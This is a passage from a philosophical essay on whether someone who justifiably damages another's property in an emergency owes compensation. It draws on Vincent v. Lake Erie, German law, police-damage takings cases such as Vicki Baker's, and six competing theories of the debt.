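Munn is weaker evidence against the hiker's debt than it looks. The captain thought that trying to leave would probably damage both the ship and the wharf, while staying might damage the wharf. As Sussmann observes, it is hard to say that he saved the ship at the wharf's expense, since the wharf too may have been better off with the ship tied to it. Munn also owned the coal and so had gained from the ship's visit.

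A more serious challenge comes from English law, in which private necessity seems to be a complete defence. In *Cope v. Sharpe* (1912), a man burned heather on a neighbour's land to stop a fire from reaching land where his employer had shooting rights. The Court of Appeal held that he was justified, so he did not have to pay for the heather. According to Sussmann, English judges reach this result by tacitly assuming that a lawful act cannot make anyone liable, so they ask only whether the defendant was at fault. The same assumption makes the hiker's debt look puzzling, and the judges seem not to have argued for it.

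Even in England the position was not quite so firm. In a 1950s case about a tanker that discharged oil to save itself, Justice Devlin said he was not prepared to hold, without further thought, that a man may damage another's property to save his own without paying for the damage. He thought saving lives was a different matter. An Act of 1847 also made shipowners liable for damage to harbours and docks whether or not anyone was at fault, which gave much the same result for docks as Vincent and helps to explain why English judges had so little occasion to consider a case like it. The Exchequer Court held that the Act did not apply in Newfoundland.

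### Cargo and bread

In *Mouse's Case*, from the early seventeenth century, a storm off Gravesend threatened a barge carrying forty-seven passengers. One passenger threw another's casket, containing £113, overboard to lighten the barge. The casket's owner, Mouse, sued him and lost. The judges held that anyone may throw goods overboard to save the lives of those on board. If the ferryman had overloaded the barge, Mouse could recover from him, but if the storm alone caused the danger, "every one ought to bear his loss". The Vermont judges repeated these words in Ploof, so Schauer, in *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* (2022), doubts the Minnesota court's claim that Ploof would have had to pay for a damaged dock.

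It seems hard on Mouse that he should pay for everyone's survival. Had the forty-seven shared the loss equally, it would have cost them about £2 8s each. The law of the sea has a rule of this kind, called general average, though it did not extend to a barge on a river. If a captain throws one merchant's cargo overboard to save the ship and the other cargo, the owners of everything that was at risk share the loss in proportion to what each had at stake. If L is the loss, Vᵢ the value of one owner's property and V the value of all the property at risk, that owner bears

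L × Vᵢ / V.

Suppose the ship is worth $600,000, Ann's cargo $300,000 and Ben's cargo $100,000, and the captain throws all of Ben's cargo into the sea. The loss is a tenth of the total value, so the shipowner pays Ben $60,000, Ann pays him $30,000, and Ben bears the remaining $10,000.

Under both general average and Vincent, the owner of the lost or damaged property does not bear the whole loss, but the two assign it differently. Under general average, Ann pays although she threw nothing overboard, whereas the compensation thesis puts a special duty on the person who infringed the right. We cannot use the cabin case to decide which principle is correct, because the hiker pays for all the damage under either one. She caused it, she alone gained by it, and the owner's furniture was in no danger until she arrived.

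O'Brien also supported his decision in Vincent by saying that theologians hold that a starving man may take what he needs to stay alive, and that it could hardly be denied that the man must pay for it when he is able. But Weinrib explains in a 2025 lecture, *Theology in Vincent v Lake Erie*, that theologians disagreed about this. Medieval and early modern scholastics had to reconcile the ideas that people held everything in common in the Garden of Eden, that private property began after the Fall, and that a person in extreme need may use another's property. Their answers depended largely on whether private property had abolished the original common right or only limited it.

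Some scholastics treated the starving man's taking as a matter of justice and concluded that he owed compensation, while others treated it as a matter of charity and concluded that he did not. If the bread is charity from its owner, it is natural to think that the starving man need not pay for it, since people do not repay alms. Feinberg also contrasted charity with compensation, but he was describing what the hiker gives the owner.

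Weinrib thinks Vincent still puzzles people because they do not take its questions in order. They should distinguish the scope of a right, which is what it covers, from its operation, which is what happens when something opposes it. In these terms, specificationists think the blizzard affects the scope of the owner's right, while Thomson thinks it affects the right's operation. Thomson's view makes it easier to see why the hiker might still have to pay something.

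### The German Civil Code

Feinberg's example of a hiker who enters a stranger's cabin is familiar in German law, and a German work on necessity was using it by 1965, twelve years before his lecture. Under section 904 of the German Civil Code of 1900, a person may use or damage another's property if she has no other way to save somebody's life or liberty, or to save property of disproportionately greater value. The owner must not prevent her, but he can claim compensation whether or not she was at fault. *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition* (Messner-Kreuzbauer, 2024) sets out the section's history.

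The drafters of the Code disagreed with Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1797 that no necessity could make what is wrong conform with law, and who dismissed the right of necessity as merely an alleged right. German law still partly follows him. Someone who kills an innocent bystander to save a life acts wrongfully and can at most be excused. But courts in Germany and Austria have allowed a good deal of interference with property. A ship's crew could destroy undersea cables to save their vessel. In an Austrian case of 1937, guards could throw a mail bomb into the empty outdoor restaurant next door to save their own lives and an expensive printing machine. Austrian and Swiss law sometimes allow a judge to reduce the compensation, but neither cancels it automatically because the act was lawful.

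Messner-Kreuzbauer explains the combination by treating ownership as what he calls an "entitlement", a protected position that can support several more specific rights, including a right to exclude people and a right to damages. In an emergency the owner loses the right to exclude but keeps the entitlement, and so can still claim damages.

German law is awkward for Feinberg's argument. Under it, as in his account, the hiker was justified and owes compensation, but the owner had no right to keep her out during the blizzard. That is closer to Gaus's liability-right. One could reply that the owner, like Thomson's neighbour with the flamingo, may have kept a claim that he was not free to enforce. The code settles only what the owner may do and what he may recover, so it leaves open whether he kept such a claim.

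### Roads, fires and wars

The Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and most other industrial democracies have a similar rule. Few people think a city acts wrongly when it buys out a reluctant landowner to build a school. Like the hiker's payment, the city's payment accompanies a justified act, but it comes from public funds.

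The rule has a large exception, because American courts have often held that a government owes the owner nothing when it destroys property to deal with an emergency. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the mayor of San Francisco had a man's house blown up to stop a fire while the man was still carrying out his belongings. The California Supreme Court denied him compensation for the belongings he could have saved. It reasoned that individual rights must give way to necessity, that a house about to catch fire is a nuisance anyone may remove, and that otherwise one stubborn owner could destroy a city.

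These are good reasons to let the mayor blow up the house, but not obviously reasons to refuse to pay for it afterwards. An owner who may not resist the demolition can hardly endanger the city by claiming compensation later. If the fire would have consumed the house anyway, the explosion cost its owner little, but that is a reason to award a small sum rather than nothing, and it does not apply to a house that the fire might have missed.

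Another old argument against compensation is that officials may hesitate to destroy property in an emergency if they fear being sued. An American chief justice complained in 1788 that the Lord Mayor of London had failed to halt the Great Fire of 1666 because he feared that owners would sue him for pulling down the wooden houses in its path. That is a reason to protect officials from lawsuits, but London could have protected the Lord Mayor by paying the owners itself.

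In *Emergency Takings* (2015), Lee argues that courts have confused two kinds of necessity. Destroying a house may be necessary to stop a fire, but whether it is also necessary to leave the owner uncompensated is a separate question, which usually depends on what the city can afford after the fire is out. If the city cannot pay in full, Lee thinks justice requires it to pay in part. He also points out that the exception looks odd from the owner's side. If officials seize her warehouse in an emergency and use it, they must pay, but if they demolish it, they need not, although she loses the warehouse either way. After the New York fire of 1835, a statute provided compensation for the owners of buildings the mayor had demolished but did not mention people who had stored goods in them, and a long series of lawsuits followed.

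Courts have also disagreed about wartime destruction. In 1952 the United States Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for oil installations the army had destroyed in Manila to keep them from the Japanese. The House of Lords held in 1964 that the Crown had to pay for similar destruction in Burma, but Parliament then passed an Act to cancel the debt.

### Homes that the police destroy

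The exception now matters most to people whose property the police damage while pursuing someone else. In July 2020 a fugitive who had kidnapped a girl broke into Vicki Baker's empty house in McKinney, Texas, and barricaded himself inside. Her lawyers at the Institute for Justice report in *Appeals Court Upholds Ruling That City Must Compensate Innocent Woman* (2026) that officers drove an armoured vehicle over her fence, fired tear gas through the windows and blew down the doors. She put the damage at $60,000. She has never said the police should have acted differently, so her case is unusually close to the hiker's, with the public in the hiker's place.

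In 2022 a federal jury awarded Baker nearly $60,000 under the Fifth Amendment. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the award the next year. The Texas Lawbook reported that the judges relied on the narrow ground that the damage had been "objectively necessary" to prevent imminent harm, and on Baker's own acceptance that it was. They declined the city's request to rule that police action can never be a taking.

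The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal in November 2024. Justice Sotomayor (2024) called the question serious in *Vicki Baker v. City of McKinney, Texas*, a statement that Justice Gorsuch joined. She wrote that Baker would undoubtedly have received compensation if the city had razed her house to build a park.

Baker then returned to the trial court and sought the same money under the Texas constitution. That court agreed in June 2025, and the Fifth Circuit upheld its judgment on 22 May 2026 (inversecondemnation, *Uno Reverse CA5 Approves State Takings Remedy After Fifth Amendment Failed*, 2026). The judges relied on *Steele v. City of Houston* (1980), in which police had destroyed a couple's home while trying to recapture escaped convicts. The Texas Supreme Court said in *Steele* that it did not hold that the officers had acted wrongfully, only that "innocent third parties" were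 entitled to compensation (quoted in Courthouse News). This is the clearest statement by any of these courts that whether the police acted wrongfully is a separate question from whether compensation is owed. The Minnesota Supreme Court took a similar view in 1991, when it required Minneapolis to pay for a house that police had damaged with tear gas and concussion grenades.

The question is still open for owners who must rely on the federal constitution. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the cases of two more such owners. Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) recounts both cases. Police in South Bend, Indiana, fired thirty tear-gas canisters into Amy Hadley's home in search of a man who had never been there, causing at least $16,000 in damage. A Los Angeles SWAT team did about $60,000 in damage to Carlos Pena's printing shop, where a fugitive had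 barricaded himself. The appeals court in Hadley's case holds that property destroyed under the police power is never a taking, while the court in Pena's case exempts the government only when the destruction was necessary. Under the second rule, a claim like Pena's fails because the police were right to act as they did, which is the opposite of what the hiker's case suggests.

Lack of money is seldom why governments refuse to pay such owners. *Public Benefit Private Burden* (2026), a study by the Institute for Justice, found that they often refuse when they could easily afford to pay. The Institute represents Baker and is an advocacy group that brings these lawsuits, but nobody has suggested that paying $60,000 would have bankrupted McKinney. In Lee's terms, leaving Baker to pay for the damage was not necessary, even if destroying the house was.

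### Rights that nobody pays for

Schauer asks why the state compensates someone when it justifiably takes his land, but not when it justifiably overrides his right to free speech, equal treatment or a public trial. Hardly anyone suggests that it should pay in those other cases.

One of his examples is a speaker whose audience is about to turn violent. The police must first try to control the crowd. If they cannot, and there is a real danger of mass violence, they may stop the speech, although the speaker has done nothing wrong. She has lost the exercise of a constitutional right for the good of others, much as a landowner loses a field to a motorway, and she goes home with nothing. Another example is Barbara Grutter, a white applicant whom the University of Michigan Law School rejected under an admissions policy that took race into account. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that a compelling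 interest in diversity justified the policy. It did not occur to anyone that the law school might owe Grutter something for having justifiably overridden her right. (The Court turned against such policies in 2023, but this does not affect the puzzle about what she was owed if the earlier decision was correct.)

Courts put a price on lost liberties whenever the state takes them away wrongfully, so having a price does not distinguish land from speech. In one case that Schauer cites, a jury valued the damage that a false newspaper report had done to a public official at $22,000. The Supreme Court set the award aside to protect the freedom of the press, so the official had to bear the loss for the public's benefit.

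Schauer offers two responses. The first is that the practice is a mistake. If the state owes something when it overrides a right to land, it should also owe something when it overrides other rights, so it ought to offer the speaker some redress, which might be money, another benefit or perhaps only an expression of regret. This would change American constitutional law a great deal. It would also remove a problem for the compensation thesis, which covers claim-rights in general, not only rights to property.

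On the second account, we have misunderstood what a right is. A right to speak is only a right that nobody stop you from speaking without an especially strong justification. Schauer compares the speaker to a defendant in a criminal trial, who has no right to go free, only a right that the state prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt before it imprisons him. If the police had a strong enough reason to stop the speech, the speaker lost nothing she had a right to, so nobody owes her anything.

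The comparison with the criminal trial helps less than it should. Suppose a jury convicts an innocent man on evidence that did put his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and new evidence clears him ten years later. He received the standard of proof he was entitled to, yet most people think the state owes him something for the ten years. Perhaps he also had a right not to go to prison for something he did not do. If so, he had a right to more than the heightened standard of proof, and the same may be true of the speaker.

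The second account also implies too much. If the owner of the cabin had only a right that nobody break in without a very good reason, the hiker seems to owe him nothing, because she had such a reason. Schauer sees that his account fits badly with compensation for land. If it is correct, paying landowners is the exception that needs explaining, perhaps by the wording of the Fifth Amendment or an old habit of thinking of land as more real than other things people have rights to. He deliberately does not choose between the two accounts. For anyone confident that the hiker should pay, the first has the advantage, since it keeps her debt and implies only that we should be more generous to others.

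### Legal awards and moral debts

Vincent shows that the law can coherently treat an act as lawful and prudent, forbid the owner to resist it, and still order the person who did it to pay. It is harder to tell from the cases whether the payment is also a moral debt. Baker's claim failed in 2023 and succeeded in 2025 because she relied on a different constitution the second time, although what McKinney morally owed her had not changed. Munn lost partly because of omissions in his lawyers' pleadings. A legislature may also have good reason to leave a moral debt unenforced if collecting it would cost more than it is worth, or to impose liability where there is no moral debt, for example so that harbour owners need not prove negligence every time a ship hits a pier.

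Agreement among judges could still count as evidence, since they hear both sides and have to apply their rulings to later cases, but it is not independent evidence. O'Brien defended the result in Vincent by comparing it to the cases of a borrowed cable and a starving man, which he presented as beyond dispute, and Bohlen thought it "obviously just" that the person who benefits should bear the cost. Feinberg asked his audience to make the same kind of judgement about the cabin, so someone who cites Vincent in support of the hiker's debt is largely counting one intuition twice. The German rule has a longer and partly separate history, so its agreement is stronger evidence. Even so, Messner-Kreuzbauer attributes that agreement to a tradition in which lawyers settle practical rules without first settling the moral theory behind them, so they can all accept that the hiker must pay while having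 quite different ideas about why.

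## Why the person who acted justifiably should pay

Lawyers can agree that the hiker must pay but disagree about why, and the reason matters when the facts change. If she must pay because she gained, for example, someone who breaks into the cabin to save another person may owe nothing. Every explanation must also answer an objection that Sandy Steel (2025), in *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, sums up as "no duty in, no duty out". According to this objection, if the hiker had no duty, all things considered, to leave the furniture alone, she has no duty to replace it.

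### Six principles

On Feinberg and Thomson's infringement account, a person whose right is justifiably infringed still has a claim to compensation. The hiker's need outweighed the owner's right but did not cancel it, so the owner can still claim the value of his chairs after the storm. Gardner and Raz's continuity thesis is one explanation of how the claim survives.

The enrichment account instead bases the debt on the hiker's gain at the owner's expense. The law of restitution makes people give up gains they have no right to keep, even if they did nothing wrong to get them. For example, someone who receives a bank transfer by mistake has to return the money. Dennis Klimchuk, a Canadian philosopher of law, has explained the debt in cases of necessity this way. The objection about duties does not apply to this account, because a person can owe restitution without having breached a duty.

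The hiker's gain is harder to identify. She gained her life, but nobody thinks she owes the owner what her life is worth. If she burnt a carved chair worth $2,000, she got about as much heat as $20 worth of firewood would have given her, and $20 is clearly too little to pay. Gregory Keating (2005) gives a better answer in *Property Right and Tortious Wrong in Vincent v. Lake Erie*. Before anyone tied a ship to Vincent's dock, most of the risk of loss from the storm lay with the shipping company. The company moved part of that loss to Vincent, and it would enrich itself unjustly by leaving it with him. Its unjust gain is therefore the $500 it saves by not repairing the dock, and the hiker's is the $2,000 she saves by not replacing the chair. These amounts are right, but only because Keating defines the gain as the owner's unpaid loss.

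Gaining from someone else's loss is not enough to create a debt. Steel imagines a car that goes out of control on a highway, through nobody's fault, and smashes into the car in front of yours, which shields you from injury. You have gained from the other driver's loss, but it would be surprising if you had to pay for her repairs. Unlike you, the hiker burnt the chairs herself, so an account based only on gains and losses is incomplete.

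Keating's main proposal is a version of the conditional account, on which the harm was permissible only on condition of payment. In 1959 the Harvard law professor Robert Keeton described some liability without negligence as "conditional fault", meaning that doing a certain kind of damage is not wrong, but doing it without paying is. Keating thinks that necessity extinguished Vincent's right to keep the ship away, so the company's debt cannot rest on that right. It would have been wrong, however, to save the ship by damaging the dock and then leave the dock unrepaired. *Nuisance as a Strict Liability Wrong* extends this analysis to the law of nuisance, where a business may act reasonably and still have to pay for harming its neighbours.

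The same idea appears in international law. *Investment Tribunals: The Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity* explains that, according to the official commentary on state responsibility, compensation may be "a proper condition" for letting a state rely on a defence such as necessity. Otherwise the state could shift the cost of protecting its own interests to innocent third parties. Hungary accepted this principle when it pleaded necessity in its dispute with Slovakia over dams on the Danube.

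On its own, though, the conditional account does not explain much. Anyone who believes the hiker owes a debt also believes that it would be wrong of her not to pay, and we want to know why. Keating appeals to an ideal of fairness, on which whoever benefits from an act should also bear its costs. His account is conditional in form, but the explanation comes from fairness, and he treats unjust enrichment as one aspect of fairness.

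The project-based account appeals to a slightly different kind of fairness, on which people should bear the costs of their own projects. It comes from the philosopher Loren Lomasky, who contributed an essay on compensation to Chapman's collection *Compensatory Justice* (1991) and who grounds rights in people's need to pursue their own projects. The trip through the mountains was the hiker's project. The owner had no part in it, and presumably wanted the cabin and its chairs for projects of his own. This neatly explains why the neighbours need not contribute. It is less convincing for someone who escapes from a kidnapper and shelters in the cabin, because staying alive is hardly a project in the way that a backpacking trip is. The account also needs a way to determine which losses count, since the new baker's project takes customers from the old baker and she owes him nothing.

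In *Private Law and Public Right* (2011), Weinrib traces the debt to what a legal system must do to make people's rights fit together. He takes from Kant a distinction between private right, which covers what two people owe each other apart from any institutions, and public right, which covers what courts and legislatures must do to secure everyone's rights in one system. Public right can change how a court decides a case without changing the underlying rights. In Kant's example, a horse thief cannot pass on ownership he does not have, but a court may let someone who innocently bought the horse in an open market keep it, because buyers cannot check every earlier sale.

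Weinrib thinks that, as a matter of private right, a dock owner may exclude anyone. But once the dock is part of a system of property that also includes ships, its owner must tolerate a use that preserves a ship. Weinrib finds the terms of this permission in the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel von Pufendorf, whose conditions resemble those of the later German Civil Code. You may damage another person's property to save your own if there is no more convenient way to do so, if what you destroy is not worth more than what you save, and if you pay for its value, unless it would have been lost anyway. Weinrib compares this to the way constitutional courts decide whether a law that limits a right is necessary and proportionate. The ship had to use the dock, even though this damaged it, but the company did not have to leave the damage unpaid, so the permission does not extend to that.

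This is Lee's argument about burning cities applied to private people, and it is a good one. But it assumes that Vincent has a claim to payment unless something removes it, so that the company would need a justification for not paying. Weinrib does assume this when he says that necessity limits the owner's right without negating it, so his account is closer to Thomson's than its Kantian vocabulary suggests.

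In *Private Right and Public Right*, a comment on Weinrib's later book, Steel doubts that the legal system has much to do with it. Suppose someone has to stand on your dock for a moment to save his life. Pushing him off would be wrong even if there were no courts, and a law that allowed it would be mistaken. Steel cites *Depue v. Flatau*, a 1907 Minnesota case in which a family sent a sick visitor out into a freezing night. He also points out that the need to make rights consistent does not tell us when compensation is due. One could equally use it to argue that careful drivers must pay for every injury they cause, or that a person who fights off a mugger must pay the mugger's medical bills.

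Steel's own view, the most recent of the six, is that compensation is a fair price for being allowed, exceptionally, to use what belongs to someone else in a way that does harm (*Compensation for Permissible Harm*, 2026). His two earlier comments help explain this view. Steel notes that people have a duty to help others in serious danger only when the danger is imminent, it threatens someone's life or fundamental interests, and helping requires little sacrifice. Nobody thinks Vincent had a duty to give up $500 to save a company's ship, but he would in effect have to do so if the company could damage his dock without paying.

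If the company is going to pay, Vincent loses very little by letting the ship stay, and Steel thinks that refusing would then harm the company gratuitously. The prospect of payment is therefore part of why the company may use the dock. This offers an answer to the objection about duties, which presupposes that we can first establish that the act was permissible and then ask separately whether anything is due. On Steel's account, at least when only property is at stake, we cannot establish that the act was permissible without assuming that the owner will be paid.

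### Where the principles disagree

All six principles imply that Feinberg's hiker owes something. They come apart in other cases:

- A hiker finds the cabin unlocked, shelters there for three days and leaves it exactly as she found it.
- A crew ties its ship to a dock in a storm. The ship damages the dock and then sinks anyway.
- A passer-by who is in no danger breaks into the cabin to save an unconscious stranger.
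- A hiker breaks in who has no money and never will have any.
- The hiker breaks in while the owner is away, but if he had been at home he would have had a duty to open the door.

The table gives the answer that each principle most naturally supports.

| Ground of the debt | No damage | The ship sinks | Saving a stranger | The hiker can never pay | The owner should have opened the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
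| Infringed right | Nothing, as there is no loss | The company pays | The helper pays | She has a debt she cannot pay | Nothing, if his duty removed his right |
| Enrichment | Perhaps a fee for lodging | Little or nothing | The stranger pays | She has a debt she cannot pay | Nothing, as her gain is not unjust |
| Condition | Nothing | The company pays | Unclear | She may not enter, unless the condition is to pay when able | Unclear |
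| Projects | Nothing | The company pays | Depends on whose project the rescue is | She has a debt she cannot pay | The hiker pays |
| Public right | Nothing | The company pays | The helper pays | She has a debt she cannot pay | The hiker pays |
| Fair payment | Nothing | The company pays | The stranger pays | She may enter, and pays if ever able | Nothing for what he had to give |

The undamaged cabin is mainly a problem for two of the principles. A lawyer who thinks in terms of enrichment may want to charge the hiker for three nights' lodging, since people ordinarily pay for it. If the owner rents the cabin out in summer for $100 a night, $300 does not seem absurd. But nobody was going to rent it in a blizzard, and most people would probably be satisfied if she wrote to thank him. Weinrib's account directly implies that she owes nothing for her stay, because the emergency licenses the use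 and only damage goes beyond the licence.

Steel reaches the same result by restricting payment to harmful uses. This is a little awkward for someone who regards compensation as payment for a permission. The hiker who does no damage has received the same exceptional permission as the one who burns the chairs, and people usually pay for what they get, whether or not it cost the seller anything. Steel can reasonably reply that only the burden on the owner needs justifying, and the harmless hiker imposes none. But this reply makes the payment look more like ordinary compensation for a loss than like a price.

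The ship that sinks is the clearest counterexample to the enrichment account. Suppose five ships shelter at five docks and each does $500 of damage, but one of the ships sinks. On the enrichment account, the companies must pay only if they end up better off, so four of the dock owners receive $500 and the fifth receives nothing, although his dock suffered the same damage for the same reason. The fifth company did gain a few hours' use of a dock, but it is hard to believe that its debt depends on this. Steel agrees that the compensation should be the same whether or not the attempt to save the ship succeeds, and he uses the case to argue against Keating's principle that benefits and burdens should go together.

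Steel thinks Keating would weaken the rationale by appealing to the benefit that the company expected. A company that actually saved its ship is no worse off after paying for the dock than if it had left the dock alone, but a company that lost its ship and now owes $500 as well is worse off. Steel therefore suggests that the duty to pay depends on whose interests made the act permissible. The crew was permitted to damage the dock because the company stood to lose a ship, and this was true even though the ship later sank.

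The principles differ most over the helper. If the duty to compensate comes from infringing a right, the passer-by has it, because he broke the window and burnt the furniture. If it comes from the gain, it falls on the unconscious stranger. Steel also assigns it to the stranger, because her interests made the break-in permissible. In his view, the passer-by has at most a reason to compensate the owner, not a duty, except in special cases, such as when the passer-by could easily protect the owner from further harm. A parent who breaks in to save her own child would have a duty, since Steel counts the interests of people with whom one has a special relationship. In the trolley problem, someone turns a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Steel accepts that if this is permissible, the five survivors owe compensation to the estate of the person who died. Eggert, in *Compensating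 beneficiaries*, similarly denies that duties to compensate have to fall on the person who infringed the right.

People's intuitions about the helper are less settled than Steel suggests. Thomson's rescuers, who take a steak or a drug for a child who is not theirs, are helpers, and she was confident that they must pay some of the cost. Both reactions have some merit. It seems unfair to charge the only person on the mountain who acted out of kindness. But the owner has lost his furniture either way, and the stranger may have disappeared as soon as she woke up. If the owner could then claim from nobody, he would bear the whole cost of the passer-by's generosity.

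On a strict conditional account, the hiker may enter only if she pays, so if she can never pay, she must stay out and freeze, which is intolerable. A defender of the account has to weaken the condition to something like "pay when you can", as the judge in Vincent did for the starving man. Under this weaker condition, she may enter, but if she is never able to pay, the owner gets nothing and she does nothing wrong. The wide-scope duty in *Explaining Compensatory Duties*, either to do no harm or to compensate for it, has a related difficulty. A person who knows she will be unable to compensate can fulfil the duty only by doing no harm. For her to be justified in doing harm, another duty or permission would have to outweigh this one.

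If both sides stand to lose only replaceable property, Steel thinks an owner who knows the shipowner will never be able to pay may turn the ship away. He thinks the penniless hiker may still go in, because her life is in danger. But then her permission cannot depend on payment, and that dependence made his reply to "no duty in, no duty out" distinctive. The infringement account is simpler here because her permission comes from her need and her debt comes from the owner's right. Her inability to pay therefore has no bearing on whether she may enter, and she is left with an unpaid debt, like anyone else who is bankrupt.

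Suppose, finally, that the owner would have had a duty to let the hiker in, give her soup and put some logs on the fire. Steel argues that if other people have to bear some burden to save us from serious harm, we do not always have to compensate them for it. It would be strange if the hiker had to pay for the soup only because the owner was away when she needed it. An infringement theorist can agree, since it is hard to see how the owner could have a right that she not take what he has a duty to give her. Thomson's flamingo case does not help the owner here, because it involves a duty not to *stop* someone, which is weaker than a duty to provide what she takes. On Weinrib's theory, however, the owner can charge for the soup. He must tolerate the hiker's use of the cabin, but he never owed her any soup, because private law contains no duty to rescue.

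Soup and logs might cost $50, and the chairs $550. If the duty to rescue requires people to bear small costs, the owner could bear the first $50 and the hiker would owe $550. But Steel notes that some duties to help exist only if the helper can recover his costs, because the help would otherwise be too much to ask. If the owner's duty to shelter the hiker for three days at a cost of $600 is one of these, the hiker may owe the full $600. Both answers are compatible with the idea that nobody has to bear large losses for another person's benefit.

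### Defence, necessity and the sea

Steel's 2026 article begins with the law, which treats some justifications for harming people quite differently from others. He compares four: defence against an attack, private necessity, public necessity, and action against what lawyers call a common enemy, such as the sea. He concludes that some of the differences look puzzling but are justified, and that others are reasons to change the law.

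If you break a mugger's arm in self-defence, you owe him nothing. Steel thinks this is right when the attacker is culpable. The fair-payment account easily explains why. Unlike the cabin's owner, the mugger has forfeited the right that would have protected him, so you needed no exceptional permission to break his arm.

The case is different if the "mugger" was only running towards you to return your wallet. You were justified in hitting him because you reasonably believed he was attacking you, but Steel argues that you may still have to compensate him. Since he was not attacking anyone, he was permitted to defend himself against you. Suppose he could have done so only by throwing a wooden chest of yours at you, which would have cost you the £10,000 inside it. If he was allowed to impose that loss on you to prevent his injury, it seems he may also take £10,000 from you afterwards to repair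 it. This argument does not apply to the hiker. The owner may not use force to keep her from his furniture while her life depends on it, so her debt to him cannot be derived from an earlier permission to defend his property.

In cases of private necessity, the owner is innocent and the other person acts for her own sake, so fair payment supports the American and German rules over the English one. Public necessity is more like the case of the helper, because a police officer who fires tear gas into a house to catch a fugitive is not protecting her own interests. If the people whose interests justify the damage should pay for it, the public owes the compensation. People who step in to help others may hesitate if they can be sued, so Steel suggests that the law might protect them from lawsuits, perhaps on condition that the state compensates whoever suffers the damage. The American exception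 for emergencies, which Lee criticises, often provides this protection without the compensation. Steel's reasoning gives Vicki Baker a claim against McKinney whether or not the officers did anything wrong.

The rule about common enemies comes from an English case of 1828, which Deka Chambers' *The common enemy rule* (2017) describes. Commissioners responsible for part of the coast at Pagham, in Sussex, built barriers against the sea, which made the water wash with greater force onto their neighbour's land. The neighbour brought a claim and lost. Lord Tenterden held that each landowner may build whatever defences are necessary and leave others to protect themselves "in like manner".

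Fair payment offers an explanation of why the company in Vincent had to pay and the commissioners did not, even though the company saved its ship by damaging the dock and the commissioners knowingly saved their own land by making things worse for their neighbour. The crew used Vincent's dock, whereas the commissioners built on the land in their care and made no use of the neighbour's. They also had no special permission, because the neighbour could build a wall too. A later case fits this explanation well. In 1884 an English court held a railway company liable when floodwater had piled up against its embankment and it cut trenches to let the water out onto lower land. By doing so, the company used someone else's fields as a drain instead of just keeping water off its own land.

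The explanation is less convincing if the neighbour at Pagham cannot afford a wall, or if no wall he could build would hold. He is then free to defend himself only in the sense that nobody will stop him. An infringement theorist can also explain the two cases by saying that a landowner has a right that nobody send water onto his land but no right that others let in their share of the sea. But it is not obvious why he would have the first right and not the second unless it matters whether others use his land, and that distinction is central to Steel's account.

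### Does Steel need the infringed right?

Steel presents fair payment as an alternative to what he calls the popular view, that compensation is due because someone permissibly infringed a right. One of his objections is that the popular view implies that people who break in to save others owe as much as people who break in to save themselves, and he thinks they do not.

Steel also doubts that a case like Vincent involves a wrong. John Gardner believed that a person can be justified in wronging somebody. His example was *Sophie's Choice*, in which a commandant at Auschwitz tells a mother to choose which of her two children will die, or he will kill both. Gardner thought that Sophie was justified in handing over her daughter but still breached a duty to the girl. Steel replies that, whatever we think of Sophie, "Vincent is not the stuff of tragedy." A shipowner who has compensated the dock's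 owner may regret the damage, but it would be odd for him to be tormented by guilt. Steel does allow that "permissible wrong" may be the right description when someone destroys another person's home to save her own life, because the victim could not reasonably be expected to bear that loss, perhaps even with compensation.

The point about guilt works better against Gardner than against Thomson. She too reserved guilt for cases of fault, so she would expect the shipowner to have a clear conscience. The objection about the helper applies to her, but she could answer it and still hold that the owner's right was infringed. She might say that the passer-by owes the owner and can recover the money from the stranger he saved, or that his altruism is one of the considerations that reduce what an infringer has to pay.

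Steel also needs something very like the owner's right. His principle concerns the use of "another's resources", and it applies only where the permission is exceptional, meaning that the owner could have objected without the emergency. The right distinguishes the owner of the cabin from the old baker who loses his customers. It also helps Steel limit the principle. A driver who goes to the cinema imposes a small risk on other people for her own benefit, so if acting for one's own benefit were enough to require payment, she might have to pay for every injury she faultlessly caused. Steel suggests that morality contains special restrictions on knowingly harming innocent people, and that payment is due when an emergency lifts one of these for somebody's benefit. Ordinary driving may not be subject to any such restriction, although he is unsure that this is enough to exempt it.

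Steel and the infringement theorist can agree that the hiker acted against something that normally protects the owner. They disagree about whether this is enough to make her pay, or whether she must pay because she did it for her own sake. On both views, the company must pay in the case of the ship that sinks, so that case does not help us choose between them. The cases of the helper and the hiker who can never pay do help, and the infringement account handles the case of the hiker who can never pay better than that of the helper.

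### If compensation is a price

One worry about treating compensation as a payment for permission is that prices favour people who have money. If the hiker is paying to use the cabin, perhaps a rich hiker can buy her way in whenever she likes, while a poor one has to stay outside.

Some legal rules do work like this. Under a liability rule, people may take something without the owner's consent if they pay a price the state sets. If such a rule covered mountain cabins at all times, anyone with enough money could break into one for a weekend and leave a cheque. But none of the six principles allows this, because the question of payment arises only if an emergency justifies the entry. Weinrib gives the example of a developer who could greatly increase the value of her property by temporarily putting a crane on her neighbour's land. She may not do so without the neighbour's consent, whatever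 she is willing to pay, because the privilege of necessity covers only the preservation of property.

Money can still affect who may do what in an emergency when no lives are at stake. Pufendorf's rule compares the value of what is saved with the value of what is destroyed. The owner of a $500,000 yacht may therefore crush a fisherman's $5,000 boat to save the yacht, but the fisherman may not crush the yacht to save his boat, even if the boat is all he owns and the yacht is one of several. Full and prompt compensation would remove much of the unfairness, particularly if it covered the fishing he missed, but the rich would still have more occasions to use other people's property than the poor would.

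On Steel's view, nobody has to sacrifice his own property, without compensation, to save another person's. Suppose that a yacht and a fishing boat both head for the same dock in a storm, with nobody on board in danger. The dock's owner has to admit the yacht, whose owner will pay for any damage, but he may turn away a fisherman who clearly could never pay. This principle is plausible when a company is asking for help, but much less so when a man is about to lose his living. Steel could partly accommodate this, since his exception for threats to life extends to "comparable interests", and a livelihood might be one. Insurance or a public guarantee would also help, because the dock's owner would then have no reason to expect a loss.

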